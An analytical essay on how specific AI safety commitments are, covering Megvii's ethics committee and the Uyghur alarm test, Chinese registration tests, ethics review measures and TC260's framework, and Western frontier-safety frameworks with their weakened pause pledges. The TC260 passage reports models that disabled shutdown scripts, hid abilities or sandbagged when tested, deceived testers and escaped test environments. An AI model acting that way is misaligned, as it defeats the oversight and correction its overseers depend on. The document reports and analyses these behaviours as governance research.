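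The most detailed document concerns Megvii. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), an investigation by the video surveillance publication IPVM, described a confidential test report on Huawei's website. Huawei had tested Megvii's software on its own video system and listed "Uyghur alert" among the basic functions that passed. Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and deleted the report. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record.

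The test report is dated January 2018, eighteen months before Megvii published its principles, so although it is strong evidence of what the software could do, it is weak evidence that Megvii broke a promise. Human Rights Watch later corrected another well-known accusation, which had linked Megvii's Face++ software to a police surveillance app in Xinjiang. According to the South China Morning Post, the group concluded that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" on the app and that the Face++ code in it had never been in active use. There is other evidence of Megvii's involvement in the region, however. Ding's *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang* includes translated material on the company's use of AI to assist the region's "long-term peace and stability".

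Even a working ethnic alert might not clearly violate Megvii's code. Under the code's fairness principle, developers should minimise "systematic biases" and make AI available to everyone regardless of race. An alert that identified Uyghurs with few errors could pass an engineer's test for bias, and the company could argue that the code's ban on weaponising does not apply because a camera system is not a weapon. MERICS thought the ethical problem went far beyond algorithmic bias, because the government was using AI against particular ethnic groups. Neither the fairness principle nor the ban explicitly covers this use.

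The principles may be sincere rather than hypocritical. MERICS pointed out that China's leaders, who put security and stability first, see no contradiction between ethics principles and mass surveillance. Many companies did not seem to find working for the police troubling either. If their executives share the leaders' priorities, the principles may express values that foreign readers misunderstand. Even then, they would offer no protection to people whom the state treats as a threat.

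### Megvii's ethics committee

Megvii did more than most companies to build an institution around its principles. Yin Qi told Xinmin Weekly in 2020 that in July 2019, the month it published its code, Megvii had become the first Chinese AI company with a governance committee. He gave a business reason, saying that AI was coming into conflict with ethics and law so often that a company which failed to defuse these "time bombs" might not survive.

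In August 2019 Megvii applied to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, hoping to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. Its prospectus had a separate section on ethics. Dai reported that the committee would oversee ethical issues and brief the board on its decisions and recommendations, and that employees could "raise concerns confidentially" with it about improprieties, irresponsible acts or violations. According to MERICS, the committee's recommendations would draw on internal investigations as well as whistleblowing. Customers had to pledge in their contracts not to use the technology for illegal or inappropriate purposes, including human-rights abuses. *Chinese AI Firm Assures Ethics With Standalone Section in IPO Prospectus*, published by finews.asia, quotes the prospectus as saying the contracts were "structured to guard against weaponization and misuse". In a letter to investors,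 Yin called the measures "real policies, not mere words", but acknowledged that these were early days.

Elegant connected the committee to Megvii's concern for its reputation. Megvii said in its prospectus that the Human Rights Watch allegation had done the company "significant damages" that would be hard to repair completely. A false accusation is a legitimate reason to want better safeguards, but it also means Megvii designed its safeguards while trying to win back investors.

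On paper, the arrangement has three of the five parts of a specific commitment: a committee responsible for acting, the actions it takes (investigations and briefings), and one trigger, an employee's complaint. Press accounts of the prospectus mention no power to block a sale, no duty to publish findings and no penalty if the board ignores the advice. The contract clause gives Megvii grounds to object to misuse, but Megvii can use it only if it learns what a customer is doing and is willing to confront that customer, which might be a police department.

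The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of the committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM in 2020 that this was wrong. He said Megvii had approached him in mid-2019 and he had declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled". If this is right, the prospectus was inaccurate. If he declined before the August filing, Megvii listed someone who had already refused. If he declined afterwards, Megvii described the membership of a committee that had not yet assembled, which could be an honest mistake by a company that expected him to accept. This second possibility doesn't fit easily with Yin's July date, though a company can found a committee before its members meet.

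If Megvii set up the committee to protect its standing abroad, the committee failed at that too. In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, over alleged involvement in the repression of Uyghurs. The Hong Kong exchange then questioned whether Megvii had adequately disclosed the risks of US sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (2019). Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong share sale collapsed, that Megvii then tried to list in Shanghai, and that in November 2024 it withdrew that application and Yin stepped down. Yin has chaired StepFun, a developer of large language models, since January 2026.

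Little is known about what the committee did in the meantime. On the company's website, Megvii executive Fu Yingbo presented it as part of a "robust system" for carrying out the principles. Megvii's company profile, *Leader and Practitioner in AI*, still lists it alongside an ethics research institute. MERICS could not tell in 2021 whether the committee had changed anything, and none of its decisions appears to have become public since. It may have quietly stopped bad contracts, or it may hardly have met. Megvii set it up voluntarily, but the draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* included a requirement that companies form or hire such committees. China released the final trial version in April 2026.

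### What the reputation view predicts

If the sceptics are right, company texts should be vague wherever a precise commitment would constrain the company. They can be exact about what it already does, does not want to do, or must do by law. Baidu's work on car safety fits this pattern, because regulators had already required testing before cars could use the road. Megvii's apparent exception, a ban on weaponising, probably constrained the company little as long as it could decide what "weaponising" meant.

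Reputation is a weaker explanation for vague texts written by groups with nothing to sell. Danit Gal, writing for Nesta, praised the Beijing AI Principles as detailed and action-oriented, yet their article on controlling risks has no trigger, outside check or consequence. The research institute that led the drafting had no product launch to protect. Some of the vagueness must therefore have other causes, such as the difficulty of getting many institutions to agree on a text or the lack of reliable tests in 2019.

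A sceptic can also defend the prediction after the fact by saying that any promise a company kept required little sacrifice. To avoid this, the sceptic has to estimate the sacrifice before seeing what the company does. Keeping a promise to withhold a model's weights is almost no sacrifice for a developer that never releases them, but a large one for a developer that built its following on free downloads. If a developer of the second kind published a limit that its own best model might reach, with no law requiring it, and then held the model back, that would be strong evidence against the view.

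## The view that the state supplies the detail

One could excuse the general wording of Chinese AI principles by arguing that binding rules and official standards supply the details, so companies only have to name the values in their own texts. Similarly, a restaurant that promises "fresh and safe food" doesn't need to publish its refrigerator temperature if the food code sets one and an inspector checks it.

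Chinese industry figures came close to making this argument in February 2026. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* quoted unnamed insiders saying that Chinese companies were mitigating AI's risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. They spoke just before an expected wave of new models, when Chinese developers were closer to their American rivals than ever.

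The complaint could mean that outsiders look for safety rules in company policies when they should look in Chinese law. Anyone can test that claim by reading the law. The complaint could also mean that Chinese companies should meet a different standard because their culture is different. That is reasonable for privacy or offensive content, but much less so for severe risks, since a pathogen made with a chatbot's help would be equally dangerous anywhere.

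### From the Joint Pledge to binding rules

Singer's claim that work on the Joint Pledge became the foundation for two later regulations offers historical support for this view. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, sets out what those regulations require.

The first, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank search results or choose the next short video. Providers must explain the system's basic logic to users, let them turn off personalised recommendations, and provide a mode for minors. They may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. If an algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also register it with the authorities and carry out a security assessment.

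The regulation on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. It applies to AI-generated text, voices, music, images and virtual people. If a service can sway public opinion, both the companies that offer it and those that supply the technology must register their algorithms.

Several of these subjects had appeared in the Joint Pledge, including explanation, discrimination and the protection of minors. The institutional link is also plausible, because CAICT advises the industry ministry, which issued both regulations jointly with the Cyberspace Administration.

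But the pledge has no counterpart to the parts that make the regulations specific, such as the off switch, the pricing rule and the register. The Cyberspace Administration, which led the work on both regulations, is not the AIIA's patron. Regulators also had other reasons to act. The backlash against the face-swapping app ZAO, for example, had already led to labelling rules. And the themes shared by the pledge and the regulations were common in AI principles worldwide.

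Singer's account therefore supports the conclusion that officials who worked on the pledge probably contributed to the regulations too, but it is weak evidence that the companies' promises shaped the rules. Better evidence would be a drafter's recollection, or an early draft of a regulation that borrowed from the pledge's articles.

Rules can also lose detail between the draft and the final version. Article 5 of the pledge called for humans to be able to take over a system promptly. In December 2025 regulators proposed something similar for AI companions, requiring a person to take over in emergencies such as a user's suicidal thoughts. The final rule of April 2026 replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and a duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. AI Safety in China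 had expected regulators to drop requirements that companies would find hard to meet at scale. The final rule became stricter for children, banning virtual partners for minors and requiring parental consent for users under 14.

### Registering and testing a chatbot

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the same approach to chatbots. A company must complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public in China a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration had counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, and many more have registered since.

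TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, described the assessment in its basic security requirements of February 2024. A recommended national standard of the same name took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a provider goes through three main tests:

1. **Training data.** Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. **Answers.** The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
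3. **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, which keeps a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything.

The provider submits the results when it registers. The 31 risks include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

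This is good evidence for the view. Tencent's principles don't specify a test method, but a Tencent chatbot has to meet numerical pass marks before the public can use it. The requirement has all five parts of a specific commitment: an actor (the provider), an action (running set tests), a trigger (a planned launch), a check (regulators examine the results) and a consequence (a service that fails to register cannot lawfully launch).

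However, the tests measure a service's answers rather than the capabilities of the model behind it. A pass rate of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or biased replies, but even one usable recipe for a nerve agent would be too many. The tests also reveal little about how an open-weight model will behave once someone has removed its safeguards.

Companies also have duties after launch. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2024), a law firm's bulletin, described a draft standard that would label AI-generated content with both a visible or audible notice for users and hidden data in the file recording where it came from. Labelling became mandatory in September 2025. Since November 2025, general cybersecurity rules have also required network operators to report larger incidents, in most cases within four hours, so an AI company that suffers a serious breach must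 tell the authorities. These rules cover harm to networks and data, so a worrying result in a laboratory test would not normally have to be reported.

### The ethics review measures of April 2026

The industry ministry and nine other bodies published trial measures for AI ethics review on 2 April 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by lawyers at Han Kun, says the measures turn abstract ethical principles into procedural thresholds that companies can implement and others can check, which is almost exactly the view that the state supplies the detail.

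Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI responsible for their own reviews, and tells them to set up ethics committees. MIIT's draft of August 2025 had limited this to organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", but the final text drops that phrase. Even so, not every AI start-up must have a committee, because Article 9 refers back to China's general ethics rules of 2023, which require one where research touches ethically sensitive areas. Those rules are available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). An organisation without a committee can send its projects to an outside service centre. DeepSeek is among the companies that have a committee.

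The measures apply to research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* lists, in translation, the six subjects the committee focuses on: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. These closely match the company principles of 2018 and 2019, but the measures add questions for each. For controllability, reviewers ask whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, whether users can guide it and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

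A committee can answer these questions about a real product, but it could not assess one using the word "controllable" alone. The answers still depend on judgement because the measures set no threshold for "reasonable" disclosure or "sufficient" privacy protection.

A normal review has four steps:

1. The project's leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a written promise to follow ethical rules. The plan covers the algorithms, the sources of data, the test methods and the expected users.
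2. At least five committee members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If a project carries no more risk than daily life, two members can review it instead.
3. Within 30 days, the committee approves the project, rejects it or asks for changes. Geopolitechs translates this last option as "approval after modification", but in the official Chinese text the committee reviews the project again after the changes. The applicant has three working days to appeal.
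4. The committee checks approved projects again, generally at least once every 12 months, and can suspend or end them.

The trade newspaper 中国电子报 lists three kinds of project that need outside experts: systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health. After the committee's first review, a panel organised by the authorities has 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules. Later checks generally come at least every six months.

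Article 26 lets a project skip the expert review if it already goes through registration, filing or licensing and the regulator includes ethics among the conditions. Many public chatbots go through registration, so this exception could cover some of the most widely used systems. The number of systems exempted depends on what regulators count as an ethical condition.

The measures set no fines. Article 32 refers violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A company that leaked personal data during a project could face penalties under the personal information law, but it is less clear what would happen to a company whose committee approved a dangerous model after a careless review. Committees register with a national platform and send it annual reports, but the measures do not require them to publish their decisions.

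The final text also narrowed the risk assessment required of applicants. The draft asked them to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final version requires them to assess only risks from its expected application. Most severe risks other than loss of control come from people using a model in ways its developer did not intend, so a company could complete the form without considering those risks. A committee could still raise misuse when it weighs a project's risks against its benefits.

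Geopolitechs describes a stronger system in its commentary than in its translation of the measures. The commentary mentions proof of ethics review as a condition for registering an algorithm, and compulsory human overrides for algorithms that manage delivery workers. Neither requirement appears in the articles of the measures, though reviewers do have to ask about "algorithmic exploitation".

Much of the practical detail is still to come. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the industry ministry announced trials in May, starting in provinces with national AI pilot zones. *AI Safety in China* reported that CAICT and another institute plan standards on risk assessment, committees and reviewers' skills, and CAICT may set up a service centre itself. CAICT, the think tank that leads the AIIA, could therefore both write the standards for ethics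 reviews and sell the reviews. The measures do forbid a centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert review of the same project.

The reviews are also poorly timed for severe risks. A committee first reviews a project before work begins, when nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Project leaders must report changes in risk, but the measures do not specify any test result that counts as a change. A developer could train and release several models between yearly checks.

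### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

A voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, sets out official thinking about severe risks in much more detail. TC260 published the third version on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and with help from research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

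TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific than the general language of 2019. Its preface describes AI systems that increasingly improve themselves, and raises the question of whether humans could become unable to predict and control the speed and direction of progress. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 also calls for shared rules for dealing with catastrophic risks.

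The list of risks includes models that take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

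TC260 describes cyberattackers who give orders in ordinary language and leave the technical work to AI. It also says that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might launch an attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate goal. The first version of the framework, from 2024, already covered the danger that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

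TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models, and that developers cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders struggle to check safety rules that a company designs alone.

The framework's chapter of safety guidelines has a separate part for developers of models and algorithms. Companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, told the broadcaster that the assessment system combines companies' own tests, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. TC260 grades risks by a system's setting, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, so that stricter measures apply to higher risks.

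None of this binds a company by itself. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. In the longer version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Those red lines limit users and are not a threshold at which a developer must withhold a model's weights.

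In China, a company that depends on a regulator's goodwill may follow a voluntary framework before any law requires it to, and parts of the framework may later become standards. *AI Safety in China* reported that TC260 had proposed eight new standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two, on subjects including security testing. But officials admit that the detail is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, told 央广网 that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards.

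### Which severe risks the binding rules cover

The table separates what the rules require from what they leave to developers. It lists the tests for registration as binding, because companies need to register, but omits the voluntary framework.

| Severe risk | What the binding rules require | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | Registration, content tests and labels; expert review of some systems that can steer opinion | Measuring how persuasive a model is |
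| AI-aided cyberattacks | Obeying general bans on hacking; reporting larger incidents | Testing how well a model can attack, and deciding when to withhold it |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Obeying general bans on such weapons; refusing questions that the provider should block | Testing whether a model gives real help to a non-expert, and deciding when to withhold it |
| Loss of human control | User control, monitoring and emergency plans; expert review of some highly autonomous systems | Testing for deception or resistance to shutdown, and deciding when to stop |

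Manipulation receives by far the most attention, which fits the state's long-standing concern with public opinion. Even here, the rules are designed to stop content and campaigns that the authorities oppose, and they offer little protection against manipulation by the state.

For the three other risks, the rules contain procedures but no threshold. TC260 comes closest to setting one in its 2024 requirements, where it tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The same document contains exact pass marks for training data and refusals, so TC260 knew how to write measurable requirements but included none for these dangers, perhaps because good tests hardly existed in early 2024.

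The rules also have gaps in scope. The interim measures on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a developer could use a powerful model internally, or offer it only abroad, without registering it under those measures. The ethics review would still apply to the developer's research, with the limits described above.

A general AI law might fill some of these gaps, but the scholars who have drafted one disagree about how specific it should be. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. According to *AI Safety in China*, it would ban some uses and classify other systems as high-risk, including some that might trigger systemic risk. Two articles in state media that month argued against a single national AI law, partly because it would be too rigid for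 a fast-moving technology.

### "Complete passivity" and the legal baseline

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, objected to leaving safety to the government and called deferring to it entirely "complete passivity". Even a regulator that knows about a new ability needs more time to write a rule than the developer needs to run a test. A company that waits for instructions will do nothing about a danger until officials have noticed it, agreed on a response and published it.

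The reply is that Chinese companies start with stricter legal requirements. Whatever their own principles say, they must label AI-generated content, report serious incidents and pass tests before launching a public chatbot. An assessor who looks only at voluntary policies will miss these duties, and may give more credit to a company that promises a safeguard than to one already legally required to provide it. The complaint about a Western lens is justified on this point.

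Each side is right about different risks. Chinese law gives companies a rule to follow on content labels and a regulator to answer to. For hacking, TC260 describes the danger, but no binding score determines when a model is too capable to release as a free download.

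## The view that developers must state their own limits

A developer usually learns what a new model can do before any regulator or customer does, while it is waiting to sell the model. Because it is hard to judge test results fairly when a sale is near, supporters of frontier-safety frameworks want developers to write down in advance which tests they will run and which results will make them stop. A limit written early also lets outsiders compare the company's later conduct with what it said it would do.

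METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve policies.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its safety framework four days before governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024. It was only the third frontier developer to publish one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version. In the Seoul Commitments, each signatory agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France.

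The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments released has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Outcome 1, on managing risk, has the first five:

- **I.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. They explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close a model is to them.
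- **III.** They describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will protect unreleased model weights.
- **IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below it, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** They keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Under Outcome 2, accountability, companies agree to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs (VI). Under Outcome 3, transparency, they agree to publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information (VII), and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance (VIII).

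Paragraph IV is the most demanding because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk is below them. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider takes part. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

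At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, the leading American developers were still using their own thresholds.

### How a framework works

The three best-known frameworks have changed repeatedly. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026. OpenAI's second version is from April 2025, but the company was still applying it in September 2026 while it worked on new rules for training. All three follow roughly the same steps, though some are more precise than others.

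A developer first names the risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers large-scale manipulation, though it calls that threshold exploratory. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but has no separate row for cyberattacks.

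The second step is to test what the model can do. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before the first public release of a new frontier model, and considers further tests when a later version is much more capable. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real user might add. They also set an alert threshold, which is meant to warn them before the model reaches the dangerous level. A model might deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is either to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

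The developer then compares the results with a threshold. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Anthropic has tried to set a numerical threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress doubles in speed if two normal years' gains happen in one year. Because these gains multiply, that requires a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic corrected the definition in July 2026, clarifying that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress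 would have been much slower without AI. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs protection against misuse before release, and one that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. Anthropic screens conversations for dangerous content with programs called classifiers, controls access, and rewards people who report ways around its defences. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against theft of the weights for each threshold. It may accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, although it acknowledges that a release can let people remove a model's safeguards.

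The companies differ in who then decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on rival models already being dangerous, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name.

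The last step is to report. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed. It must get an outside review if the trustees ask for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments when a model poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes that company's latest practice. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI publishes test results at release and has outsiders test its most capable models.

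### A halt clause under the five-part test

OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous hacking ability is among the strictest in these documents. A model is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

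| Part | OpenAI: halting work on a Critical cyber model |
|---|---|
| Actor | There: the safety group advises, and OpenAI's leaders decide |
| Action | Partly there: halt development, with no list of the work that must stop |
| Trigger | Partly there: a described ability, with no test score |
| Outside check | Partly there: outsiders test the most capable models before public release, but the halt applies earlier |
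| Consequence | Missing |

This is far more specific than anything in the ethics principles of 2018 and 2019, but it is still not a fully specific commitment. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending its own halt.

The clause soon became relevant in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model in development, might be Critical. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

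OpenAI sacrificed research progress, reporting "great cost and delays" from the new security requirements. It is less clear that the clause worked, because the company was also responding to a security breach by its own models in July. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest controls, while many other tasks stayed on hold. Because the clause doesn't define "further development", an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI followed its wording or only its intent.

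### The retreat from pausing alone

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. The rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

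Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protection is as good. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, where a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

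Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It remains free to pause in other cases and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

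The other companies' frameworks contain similar reasoning. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then probably add little risk. For misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release, so a lack of them would not stop development or internal use.

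Each company may be right about its own release, yet together they could lower the standard for everyone. Suppose one developer releases a model that is good at hacking and has weak safeguards. A second developer can argue that its similar model adds little danger, and a third can point to both. If the first model is open-weight, developers can keep making that argument indefinitely.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its seven reviewers, who included Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, assessed nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They said a "moving goalpost" had undermined frameworks across the board. No company offered to pause first, and Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing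 or pausing frontier development only if several companies in several countries did so together under terms that others could verify.

The new conditions are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments. Anthropic can reply that the signatories allowed for changes of approach and that it published its reasons. But changing how a company keeps its risks below a threshold is different from allowing it to exceed the threshold because a rival has done so.

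The disagreement depends largely on how rivals would respond to a pause by a leading developer. If a pause would persuade governments or competitors to act, dropping the promise gave up an important way to slow a race. Anthropic's argument is much stronger if competitors would take the lead instead. OpenAI's pause in August was too short and too limited to settle this.

### Thresholds without numbers, and few outside judges

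The reviewers also found that frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The institute advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's section on governance is a single paragraph, and the institute could not tell which body there could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

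A written process also needs people to carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

Companies have a reasonable explanation for the missing numbers. Anthropic's policy once fixed the share of computing power used to draw out a model's abilities in tests, and required a sixfold safety margin. The company replaced both with general requirements in 2024 because methods became outdated and the science was too immature to predict the right margin. It also argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective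 judgement than it would like.

Even when there is real uncertainty about a test, a developer doesn't have to leave the decision entirely to its own executives. It could give an outside panel the right to decide unclear cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, identifies another gap. The framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards give little detail on how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

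Anthropic has gone further than most on outside review. It plans a yearly third-party check of whether it followed its own procedures, and it bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. It describes outside review of these reports as an experiment because no established organisations or methods exist for it. The yearly check covers procedure only, so Anthropic could pass it after making a poor judgement about a dangerous model.

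### What frameworks add to principles

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Chinese texts of 2019 often promised only to "continuously improve" safety, which sets no deadline for a company to miss. Publishing each version of a framework also makes retreats visible. The Future of Life Institute could identify the weakened pause promises because the companies had once written stronger ones.

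Signing a promise to write a framework does not guarantee that a developer will publish one. In July 2026, the institute found no published framework from Zhipu, the original Chinese signatory at Seoul, although the Future of Life Institute had listed one as published in November 2025.

Some company texts have also helped shape binding law. GovAI describes frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Singer similarly describes the Joint Pledge as a first stage of Chinese regulation, but the American frameworks, unlike the pledge, already contained thresholds.

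Frameworks do not give any outsider the power to overrule the company, and the developers themselves now ask for such a check. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, and for government action to help developers slow down together.

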